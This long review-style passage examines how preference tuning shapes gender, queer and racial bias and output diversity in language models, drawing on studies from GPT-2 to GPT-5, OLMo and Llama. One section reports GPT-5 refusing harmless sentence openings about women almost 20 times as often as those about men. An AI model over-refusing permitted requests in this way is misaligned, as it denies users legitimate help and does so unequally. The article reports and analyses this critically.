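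With DPO alone, the four models' WinoQueer scores ranged from 57.7% (Pythia 2.8B) to 83.5% (Llama 7B). With supervised fine-tuning first, Pythia 2.8B was close to even at 50.7%, while Llama 13B reached 91.5%. The researchers emphasise that Llama 13B did badly on both WinoQueer and the regard test. Across the other three models, adding the supervised step lowered the WinoQueer score but raised the gap in negative regard, so the two tests give opposite results on which method is worse.

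A score above 50% does not mean that DPO made the models more willing to produce these statements. If DPO cut the probability of the statement about transgender people by 10% and the one about cisgender people by 30%, the first would still have the higher reward. The test also does not control for familiarity. Hardly anyone would write "Cisgender people are unfit for professional work", so tuning might favour the transgender version for reasons unrelated to stigma. Running the test with flattering statements would help to settle this. If "Transgender people are excellent at professional work" also won most of its comparisons, the scores would be weak evidence of prejudice.

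The researchers tested whether tuning had preserved an older bias by correlating each statement's standing in the reference model with its implicit reward. The correlations were positive but weak in the Llama models, at most 0.21, and zero or negative in the Pythia models. On this evidence, inherited bias explains only a little of what DPO rewarded.

### Which biases developers measured

The paper includes a survey of how developers had tested the 15 model families ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The list, which includes GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, is now more than two years out of date. Three families had no documented bias evaluation. For most of the rest, developers relied on red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), public benchmarks, or both.

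Winogender and WinoBias, which test whether a model links occupations to women or men, include no other genders. The gender questions in BOLD, a benchmark of open-ended text, are also binary. Discrim-Eval, which Anthropic used, has a "non-binary" category, and BBQ, a question-answering test, includes transgender men and women. Only Anthropic had documented a check for bias in preference judgements rather than in the model's answers.

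A developer using only the binary benchmarks could have widened every gap in the table above without noticing. This convincingly explains how such a side effect might go unfixed before release, although the survey doesn't establish that this happened with any of these products.

### How a small preference can change the balance of stories

Besides stigma, the other charge against tuning is that it makes answers more alike. The mathematics of preference training shows when minority characters would disappear and when they wouldn't.

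Write π₀(y) for the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) for the tuned model's probability, and R(y) for the reward. The usual goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the tuned model's answers. It measures how far the tuned model has moved from the original, and β sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can bring no gain, which means that R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

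π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

In words, the tuned probability is proportional to the original probability times the exponential of the reward divided by β.

Suppose a model's love stories feature straight couples 90% of the time and same-sex couples 10% of the time, and β is 0.1, as in the Contextual AI models. If both kinds of story receive equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for both and the split stays at 90 to 10. If the straight stories receive a reward 0.1 higher, their odds rise by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, and the split becomes roughly 96 to 4.

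A reward advantage of 0.1 is very small. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of preference data, converts a difference in reward into a chance of winning a comparison. With an advantage of 0.1, raters would choose the straight story 52.5% of the time. If they chose it 57.4% of the time, the advantage would be 0.3 and the split in generated stories would be about 99.4 to 0.6. At that rate, a set of 200 stories would contain no same-sex couple about a third of the time. A developer looking at individual comparisons would struggle to notice such a slight preference among raters.

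The same arithmetic can also favour the minority. If raters chose the same-sex story 55.5% of the time, training would move the invented model to an even split. The formula therefore gives no general reason to expect preference training to strengthen a heteronormative default. The effect depends on which story the raters prefer and on the value of β.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and researchers disagree about what happens instead. Mode collapse is the usual name for answers clustering around a few possibilities. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the target itself, which is already concentrated on few answers in common settings, such as a low β. When a rare answer and a common one earn equal rewards, the formula doesn't raise the rare one's probability relative to the common one's.

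*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training with a small β can narrow the answers even more than the formula implies, because a model can learn to repeat one acceptable answer much more easily than it can learn the full range. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, because the surest way to maximise it is to give the top-scoring answer every time. On that view, the KL term only limits the narrowing that this goal causes. All of these accounts predict less variety when β is small, so a drop in variety alone can't show which is right.

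### Do raters favour familiar text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the lean might usually favour the common answer. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will give slightly higher marks to typical text even when a less typical answer is just as good. The paper calls this typicality bias.

They express it by adding α log π₀(y) to the reward, where α is the strength of the bias. In the formula, this raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, that power is 2 and the model squares its original odds. For the invented love stories, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, which leaves same-sex couples in about 1.2% of stories.

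To test the idea, the researchers used HelpSteer, a set of answers with human ratings. In 6,874 pairs where both answers had the same score for correctness, raters often considered the more typical answer more helpful. The chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher for answers one standard deviation above average typicality than for answers one standard deviation below. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

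This is good evidence that raters preferred text that is predictable to base models. It is less certain that they preferred it because it was familiar, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and organisation, and a clear answer is likely to be both more predictable and more helpful.

Applying these estimates to stories is also risky, because the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the researchers estimated α from the average probability per token. The difference hardly matters for a one-word answer. But if two 300-token love stories are identical except for the couple, and one is nine times as probable as the other, averaging spreads that gap over 300 tokens. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, the split would move only from 90–10 to about 90.4–9.6. Raters might respond to an unfamiliar kind of couple much more strongly than a per-token average implies, or they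 might not care. The HelpSteer test did not measure this, so typicality bias remains a plausible cause of heteronormative defaults, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### Variety at each stage of training

Kirk and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that RLHF reduced variety, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts. Later work has tried to identify the training step responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO then reduced it. *Verbalized Sampling* found a similar loss across the full training sequence of Tulu 3, an open family built on Llama 3.1 70B, where the diversity score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO.

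*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) complicates this account. It compares 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 15 tasks and measures how much 16 answers to each prompt differ in meaning. Two of the versions, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of training steps but with different data. The table gives the change at each step as a percentage of the base model's variety.

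| Version | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. The drop was probably so large because this step trained it to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from that already narrowed model but used a broader mix of sources, which restored a good part of the lost variety. Instruct therefore entered DPO with more variety than Think, but DPO removed the extra variety. Both versions ended up with nearly the same amount, so the choice of data affected when the variety disappeared more than how much was left.

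Versions that skipped both steps and went directly to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average. However, they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

The OLMo results give little support to the idea that safety tuning causes this kind of sameness, an explanation Dhingra notes is widespread among researchers. The largest single loss of variety came from copying the reasoning of two other models, which developers do to make a model more capable. Safety examples may still reduce variety, but this experiment didn't separate their effect from that of the other examples.

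### When less variety is an improvement

Some of the variety lost in tuning is not worth keeping because it consists of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of variety caused by removing errors from the narrowing among correct answers. This narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one coding test, around 60% on maths, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions.

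The same calculation isn't possible for stories, because they have no correct answer. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the tuned models' to about 2.6. A separate model acting as judge still preferred the tuned stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned stories became more alike in meaning but, at least in Think, used a wider vocabulary, so counting different words would have wrongly suggested that variety had increased.

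Shypula and colleagues (2025), however, found that preference-tuned models were more varied than others when they compared only high-quality answers. A base model may produce many different continuations but few good ones, so a tuned model could offer more usable stories despite a lower overall variety score.

None of these measures shows who appears in the stories. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but "cannot determine which perspectives are lost". Rios-Sialer argues that the losses fall on minorities, because models keep the dominant patterns in their data and drop the rest. The formula for preference training shows that this holds under typicality bias, which makes whatever was already rare even rarer, but it need not hold otherwise.

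Research on how models make random choices bears more directly on the question of defaults. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure named in its title to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding that the problem grows at every stage after the base model. A model with this fault could correctly state what share of weddings involve two women or two men and still write a bride and groom every time.

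### Restoring variety

The simplest remedy uses this difference between describing and sampling. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. Zhang and colleagues call this verbalized sampling, and it raised variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking directly. With Tulu 3 after DPO, it raised the diversity score from 5.3% to about 15%, two thirds of the base model's level. Safety fell only slightly, with six models refusing 97% to 98% of harmful requests under verbalized sampling, against 98.2% without it.

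Verbalized sampling recovered only two thirds of the variety in Tulu 3, so the result could be consistent with the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, though the two seem to conflict. The only such change they tested was switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which did not bring back the lost variety.

Other proposals change the training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking supervised examples from many different models. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, which gives the model a target with several peaks so that different good answers can all remain likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes rare successes count for more. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*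 (2026) describes drawing answers while the model reasons in different languages, which widened the range of cultural knowledge and values in the results.

More variety will not necessarily correct a default. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, verbalized sampling brought the frequency of each answer much closer to the state's frequency in a large collection of web text, so California came up more often than Vermont. For the invented love stories, a perfect version of the method would restore the original split of 90 to 10. Raising the 10% would require changing the base model's data or giving the rarer stories a higher reward.

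## Fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI keeps the intermediate versions of its ChatGPT models private, so outsiders can only compare successive products and can't test the models stage by stage, as researchers have done with OLMo. In *Algorithmic bias* (2025), Wyer and Black compared three versions of GPT-3 by giving each the start of a sentence to finish.

They used five openings ("can", "cannot", "should", "should not" and "Why are ... so"), each with women, men and people as the subject. They ran every prompt 2,000 times on each version and collected 90,000 completions between February 2021 and April 2022. They sorted the completions with BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings and labels each group with its most distinctive words.

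The most common topic in text about women was rape and other sexual violence, followed by abortion. One completion included the remark that rape didn't sound like "such a big deal". These two topics made up 24% of the text in the 15 largest topics for women, so most of that text was about other things. The most common topic in text about men was God, followed by superheroes, and in text about people it was rudeness. Sexual violence was not a theme for either group. Toxic text about women also increased over the three experiments, while toxic text about men decreased. OpenAI's early tuning had evidently not stopped openly abusive text.

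### The idea of harm laundering

In September 2026, Wyer and colleagues published a much larger comparison using the same openings. It covers four sizes of GPT-2, three versions of GPT-3, six of GPT-4, and GPT-5. These are 14 models, but the paper counts 15 because it tests GPT-5 twice, once with the prompt alone and once with a system instruction to continue the user's sentence. The comparison includes 10,000 completions each about women, men and people from each of the 15, or 450,000 in all.

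The paper's central idea is "harm laundering", which happens when a safety measure appears to reduce a harm but actually turns it into a form that the measure's own tests can't detect. The researchers do not accuse developers of doing this on purpose. They set three criteria:

1. Open harm declines. In this study, that means fewer topics about sexual violence and physical threats.
2. Portrayals change unequally. One group gains favourable topics that another lacks, or material relevant to a group disappears from text about that group.
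3. Toxicity classifiers give the changed text low scores.

They also propose a three-stage protocol for detecting it. An auditor first generates text about at least two groups and runs a toxicity classifier on it. High scores mean that the harm is still overt. If the scores are low, the auditor sorts each group's text into topics and compares them, checking for instance whether health comes up for only one group. Finally, the auditor runs a classifier that is sensitive to how a text portrays a group, such as a sexism detector, and counts the texts it flags (a score of at least 0.6 in this study) despite a very low toxicity score (below 0.1).

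The third criterion is weak because harmless text also gets low toxicity scores. The criteria also don't require evidence that the new inequality grew out of the old abuse. If a model stopped writing about rape and, for unrelated reasons, began to write more about fatherhood than motherhood, it could meet all three criteria without having laundered anything. The argument therefore depends on whether the remaining differences between women and men are harmful.

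### Violence disappears and topics narrow

Open abuse almost certainly declined in the newer models. Across all the models, 15 topics had "rape" or "raped" among their eight most distinctive words. Fourteen came from GPT-2 and the first two versions of GPT-3, mostly from text about women. The largest contained 1,485 of the 30,000 completions by GPT-2's biggest version. The third version of GPT-3 had one small topic of this kind, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 had none. The newer models still used words such as "harassment", but in statements that nobody should suffer it.

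The researchers also conclude that individual violent completions had disappeared, but this is less certain. They describe checking for particular excerpts from older models and for medical terms, and both checks could miss violent sentences with new wording.

Other results vary a good deal between generations. In the table, "other identities" means that a completion touched on race, religion, sexuality, disability or age as well as gender. "Disputed" completions are those the sexism detector flagged but the toxicity classifier did not. For GPT-5, the topic ratio appears to combine both versions, while the other rows use the bare prompt.

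| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics, women divided by men | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Other identities, text about women | 30.8% | 17.2% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Other identities, text about men | 29.0% | 13.1% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Disputed completions, text about women | 22.0% | 29.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Disputed completions that people confirmed as sexist | 76.9% | 69.2% | 0% | 8.3% |

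The paper's summary highlights a fall in the ratio of topics in text about women to topics in text about men, from 0.91 to 0.58 at GPT-4 (110 topics to 190). By GPT-5 the ratio had almost returned to its starting point, so the fall looks temporary.

A simple count, however, treats a topic with ten completions the same as one with a thousand. The paper also reports the Shannon entropy of the topics, which rises with the number of topics and with how evenly the text is spread among them. Assuming natural logarithms, raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common topics with the same entropy. For GPT-4 this is about 32 for women and 53 for men, a ratio of 0.60. For GPT-5 it is about 52 and 84, or 0.62, compared with 0.82 for GPT-2. The narrowing of text about women relative to text about men therefore seems to have lasted, which supports the researchers' case more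 strongly than the figure they emphasise.

Text about men became more concentrated in a few topics too. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the share of completions in the five largest topics rose from 14% to 40% for men and from 17% to 44% for women. Some of the topics that disappeared from text about women were about rape, and losing those was an improvement.

The fall in other identities, from 30.8% to 1.1%, is harder to interpret because the researchers detected these identities with HurtLex, a list of hurtful words. The measure could fall if a model stopped using slurs for disabled women but continued to write about them respectfully. The gap between women and men had also nearly closed by GPT-5, at 6.8% for women and 7.5% for men.

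Among the completions with other identities, the share flagged for LGBTQ+ terms rose from 18.6% at GPT-2 to 64.4% at GPT-4. Wyer and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining harm is concentrated on queer people. But completions with other identities had become so much less common that these flags probably became rarer overall. A rough calculation using only the text about women and men suggests that they fell from 5.6% of completions at GPT-2 to 3.7% at GPT-4. Neither figure shows whether the text was hostile.

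### Breast cancer and refusals in GPT-5

When GPT-5 was given the bare prompt, a program that recognises medical terms found "breast cancer" in 701 of its 10,000 completions about men (7.0%) and in none of the 10,000 about women. The researchers call this erasure, because a disease that overwhelmingly affects women was missing from text about them. They also say that one topic, made up of 1,997 completions about men, presents breast cancer as a men's rights debate.

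The completion they quote reads more like a menu of clarifying questions. It lists subjects that the user might have in mind, including "Can men get HPV or breast cancer?" and whether trans men can become pregnant. Someone who types only "Men can" into a chatbot hasn't asked for anything yet, so offering a list of possible questions is a reasonable reply. Whether men can get breast cancer is also a natural question to include, since many people don't know. Hardly anyone needs to ask whether women can. (The paper treats HPV as an exclusively female condition in clinical terms, but the virus also infects men and can give them cancer.)

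The topic's size is probably misleading as well. The researchers sent the prompt "Men can" exactly 2,000 times, and this topic has 1,997 completions and a label beginning "men can get", so it looks like almost the whole set of replies to that prompt. Even if all 701 mentions of breast cancer fell within it, they would account for only about a third of the topic.

Human raters labelled 23 completions from this topic and judged none of them demeaning or stereotyping. Wyer and colleagues accept this but argue that the harm lies in the distribution across thousands of replies. This kind of argument can be sound, as with the thousand wedding stories, but anyone making it needs to specify a better distribution. It's unclear why a good reply to "Women can" should mention breast cancer. A fairer test would ask the model for health advice for women and for men, and compare which diseases it covered.

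The effect of the system instruction makes the bare-prompt results even harder to rely on. With the bare prompt, the use of words about equity and empowerment differed by 20.4 percentage points between text about women and text about men. When the researchers told GPT-5 to continue the sentence, the gap was 0.9 points in the other direction. Text about women also mentions men more often than text about men mentions women, and the instruction cut that gap from 40.9 points to 8.8.

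The researchers present the instruction as a way to reduce harm, but it may matter more as a correction to the experiment. GPT-2 could only continue sentences, whereas GPT-5 with a bare prompt often replied to the user, so GPT-5 with the instruction is the better match for the older models. Some differences remained with the instruction. Text about women was more positive in tone than text about men in both versions, and the gap was wider with the instruction.

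With the bare prompt, GPT-5 also refused 11.52% of prompts about women but only 0.59% about men. Of the 967 refusals about women that included an explanation, 58.4% cited gender discrimination. Wyer and colleagues think harm laundering begins with these refusals, before the model completes any prompts. A simpler explanation is that "Why are women so" resembles the start of an insult, and GPT-5 had learned to refuse such prompts more often.

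The difference still matters to users, because every one of these openings can be completed harmlessly ("Women should not have to accept lower pay"). Refusing them is over-refusal, and it affected women almost 20 times as often as men. OpenAI's over-refusal results for GPT-6 Astra do not compare prompts about women and men, so they do not show whether this gap has closed.

### Did hidden sexism increase?

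Human raters checked a sample of the disputed completions without being told which model had written each one. They confirmed most of those from GPT-2 and GPT-3 as demeaning or stereotyping, but none from GPT-4 and about one in twelve from GPT-5. If the newer models had replaced open abuse with subtle sexism, the raters should have found much more of it in those models' completions.

The sample contained only 62 disputed completions across all generations, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the contrast is large. The raters agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73 on the 50 texts that three people labelled. Some of the sexism detector's false alarms were sentences of praise, such as "Women can achieve anything they set their minds to", which were common in an early version of GPT-4.

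Toxicity classifiers missed a lot of real sexism, but mainly in the older models, and the newer models wrote much less of it. These results show a serious flaw in toxicity classifiers, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that safety tuning concealed the harm.

The argument that hidden harm is growing depends more on regard. Across the 15 models, the size of the gap in negative regard between women and men rose with release date, with a correlation of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.81). The true relationship could therefore be strong or almost absent. The interval may also be too narrow, because its calculation assumes the models are independent, and several are closely related.

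The correlation ignores the direction of the gap. In GPT-2, text about women had more negative regard than text about men, by 0.17 standard deviations. In GPT-4, text about women had more positive regard, by 0.42 standard deviations, so a larger gap in women's favour counts towards the rise in "representational harm". In GPT-5, text about women was again more negative, by 0.33 standard deviations. This gap is about twice GPT-2's and is the best evidence in the study that a newer model portrays women less favourably.

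GPT-5 also showed a gap of 0.54 standard deviations in toxicity scores, although the scores themselves were low. The researchers describe the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as amplification rather than laundering because both kinds of classifier detected it. This complicates their account, since GPT-4 fits the pattern of a hidden change better but portrayed women more favourably than men on this measure. GPT-5 portrayed women less favourably than men, but the toxicity classifier detected that gap.

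The researchers argue that GPT-4's kinder tone was an over-correction because it came with less credibility for women. They used a program that judges whether one statement follows from another. Its average score for women being treated as "less credible or knowledgeable" was 0.506 for GPT-4 and 0.495 for GPT-2, a tiny difference. The researchers warn that the program scores this material near the top of its range for the stereotype statement, and they treat its results only as supporting evidence.

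They also say that it would count against their argument if positive tone, credibility, mentions of other identities and agreement between classifiers all rose together, because that would mean genuine improvement. GPT-4 does not meet most of these criteria. With the bare prompt, however, the "less credible" score had fallen to 0.215 by GPT-5 and mentions of other identities had partly recovered, so GPT-5, the newest model in the study, looks less like a case of laundering than GPT-4 did.

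### Safety tuning and its rivals

Wyer and colleagues name four other possible causes. The training data changed between releases, and less violent text would produce less violent models. Instruction tuning taught the models to answer in structured prose, which changes the topics regardless of harm. Filters around the newer models may have blocked some outputs. Larger models also write differently about almost everything. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, training also moved from teaching the model to refuse towards "safe-completions", in which it tries to give a safe answer instead.

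The researchers argue against the first of these because a general change in the training data should have affected text about people in the same way, and that text did not change similarly. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because filters can remove more text about women than about men, as the C4 blocklist did. Such a filter would change what a model writes about women but have little effect on what it writes about people in general.

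According to the paper, OpenAI used only supervised fine-tuning on one version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, and added RLHF for another, text-davinci-003. The gap in regard between women and men was 0.084 in text-davinci-002 and 0.019 in text-davinci-003, a reduction of 77%. Text-davinci-002 also replaced words with underscores in 53.9% of completions about women and 32.7% of those about men, which the untuned version did not do. This happened in about 15% of text-davinci-003's completions, compared with 43% of text-davinci-002's.

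Taken at face value, this contrast suggests that supervised fine-tuning causes the problem and RLHF partly corrects it. This partly agrees with the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, in which the supervised step also accounted for most of the increase in stigma. The researchers suggest that RLHF might produce laundering only at larger scale, but they compared just two models and have no equivalent pair for GPT-4. They say they found a pattern, not the effect of any particular training step, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute several of the changes to RLHF.

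These tests do not measure heteronormativity, because every prompt concerns women, men or people in general, and none involves a couple or a partner. A model could treat women and men identically and still default to heterosexual couples. The design also leaves out trans and non-binary people, as the researchers acknowledge.

### OpenAI's test with users' names

OpenAI's own research found less gender bias in newer versions of ChatGPT. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied how the chatbot treats its users. ChatGPT can remember a user's first name, so they sent it the same request under different names, such as Ashley and Brian. Their main collection contained 1.1 million real requests in English, covering 66 common tasks.

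GPT-4o then read pairs of replies without knowing which name each belonged to. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Because replies vary at random, the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

Suppose a model suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs the woman gets teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter it is the other way round. These cancel out, so the net rate is zero, as it should be when the name has no effect.

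On a random sample of requests, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, scored above 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with people's (0.86), but that check used only 50 pairs of replies. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a public summary of the research, notes that individual users are unlikely to notice these differences but that even rare patterns could do harm in aggregate.

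Eloundou and colleagues also compared the final versions of four OpenAI models with earlier versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Outsiders could not have made this comparison. They used 18 tasks, chosen partly because they showed bias, and a random sample of requests. Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the final versions.

In their example, the whole request is "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's answer to a user named Melissa was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to a user named Anthony was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the answer that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

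This is better evidence about cause than any comparison of releases. It agrees with the result from the two versions of GPT-3, where reinforcement learning also reduced a difference between women and men. But it doesn't isolate safety training, and other late adjustments may have contributed. The finding also may not extend to transgender people, since preference training after the supervised step made stigma worse on average in the open models that Ovalle and colleagues tested.

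The two research groups also measured different things. ChatGPT could treat Ashley and Brian equally while describing women in general less favourably than men, so both sets of results could be right.

OpenAI still runs the name test, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes a version with more than 600 difficult requests, again comparing names associated with women and men. OpenAI chose requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias. This makes the test demanding, but it also makes other models look better compared with GPT-4o mini, because some of the bias GPT-4o mini showed on those requests would have been due to chance.

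The name test's main weakness for studying defaults is that it measures only differences between users. If Ashley and Brian both get the same story about a bride and groom, the score is perfect. GPT-4o mini did use female pronouns for the main character slightly more often when the user had a female-sounding name, but the researchers did not look at the gender of the character's love interest.

The same method could test for something closer to a heteronormative default. ChatGPT lets users save a short profile, and Eloundou and colleagues point out that users could include their sexual orientation in it as easily as their name. They published the system messages that outsiders need to run such a test.

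## Race: open prejudice and hidden associations after alignment

Researchers can test a model for prejudice against Black people in two ways. They can ask directly, for instance by having the model describe African Americans or say whether it agrees with a stereotype, which measures overt or explicit bias. They can also measure covert or implicit bias by giving the model something that only hints at race, such as a name or a dialect, and seeing whether its answers change. "Implicit" here describes the kind of test and doesn't mean that the model has unconscious attitudes.

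Research on racial bias is useful for understanding queer erasure because researchers have tested the same model for both explicit and implicit bias, before and after tuning. They have also proposed a mechanism by which alignment could reduce explicit bias while increasing implicit bias.

### Judging speakers by their dialect

In a "matched guise" experiment, linguists play people the same message in two dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to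 be" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but allows the topic to affect the result.

The adjectives came from surveys, starting in 1933, that asked Americans which traits were typical of different ethnic groups. When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, their strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". These covert associations were less favourable than the human answers in any of the surveys, including the one from 1933, though the comparison is inexact because the surveys asked about a named group rather than speakers of a dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing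 could not explain the results.

To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt associations rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the covert associations hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap widened from about 1.4 points to 2.1 only because the overt associations improved. The researchers also say in their discussion that models trained with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice. This comparison does not support that claim, because the difference in strength could easily be due to chance. It also compares two separately released models rather than the same model before and after training with human feedback.

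In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in stages. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The base model associated African American English with both very good and very bad traits, and Standard English with neutral ones. That pattern persisted after training with each of the three methods. Mistral, another open model, started with a different pattern, which also persisted. Overt associations changed more easily than these hidden ones.

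Their training was much lighter than a commercial developer's, so they could have missed a larger effect. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3 8B, by contrast, associated nearly every trait more strongly with Standard English. The two studies suggest that human-feedback training mostly leaves dialect prejudice in place. Hofmann and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a lack of examples in common feedback datasets that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

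### Llama 3 before and after alignment

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Aligned but Blind*, concluding that alignment makes implicit bias worse. They compared the base Llama 3 70B with Meta's tuned version, using 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people to unpleasantness, guilt and weapons. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but of Meta's tuning as a whole.

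The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, "black" is more related to "grenade" and "white" to "walkman". The implicit prompts gave the model the words "walkman" and "grenade" and told it to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. An unbiased model would agree with about 0% of the explicit stereotypes. On the implicit prompts, it would choose at random and produce the stereotyped pairing 50% of the time.

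Agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the aligned one, but stereotyped pairings on the implicit prompts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The second result may not concern race at all. A model could pair "black" with "horrible" because English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good. When the researchers told the aligned model to consider the words purely as colours, it produced the stereotyped pairing 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5%, so the model gave the bad word to the Black name less often than chance. These results are compatible with the model reading "black" as a colour and applying no stereotype to Black people.

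Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This standard is reasonable if the concern is the effect on readers, but a higher score does not necessarily mean more prejudice against people.

### How ignoring race could let a stereotype through

The proposed mechanism is easiest to follow with a single prompt, the one about the walkman and the grenade:

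1. The model processes the prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes on a set of numbers called activations. In the early layers, the activations for "black" could represent a race, a colour or both. In the aligned model they mostly represent a colour.
2. Alignment has trained the model to be cautious about racial stereotypes, but that caution depends on the model representing race. Here it doesn't, so nothing triggers the caution.
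3. The model falls back on associations from its training text and writes "black" after "grenade".
4. A reader sees a Black person linked to a weapon.

If the prompt offers DeShawn and Jake instead, race is hard to miss. The caution takes effect, and the stereotyped pairing becomes less likely.

To test the first step, the researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a pairing prompt into a second prompt in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The second prompt asked whether an unspecified word referred to race or colour. The "race-blind score" is the resulting change in the probability of answering "color" minus the change in the probability of answering "race", averaged over the layers. A positive score means the activations look more like a colour than a race.

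| Words in the pairing prompt | Stereotyped pairings, aligned 70B | Race-blind score, aligned 8B | Race-blind score, base 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same, "purely as colors" | 93.6% | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" look just like colours and nothing like the names. Sun and colleagues interpret the near-zero scores in the base model as awareness of both meanings. But even the names barely moved the base model's score, so this test may work badly on base models. Their interpretation has better support from a second method, in which the models put their own activations into words. The aligned model's descriptions mentioned race about 74% less often than the base model's.

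The evidence for the second step is weaker. Most of the explicit prompts use the same ambiguous words, and on those prompts the aligned 8B model had a race-blind score of 0.005, which favours neither meaning. The aligned 70B model still rejected nearly all of the explicit stereotypes, perhaps because it had learned to disagree with statements of that form, whether or not it represented race. The aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so the researchers were looking for the mechanism behind explicit fairness in a model that lacked it.

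They then tried making the aligned 8B model represent race more strongly. In one experiment, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over halfway to chance. Inserting the activations worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but any disruption could push the answers towards chance, so a control with activations from an unrelated phrase would make it stronger.

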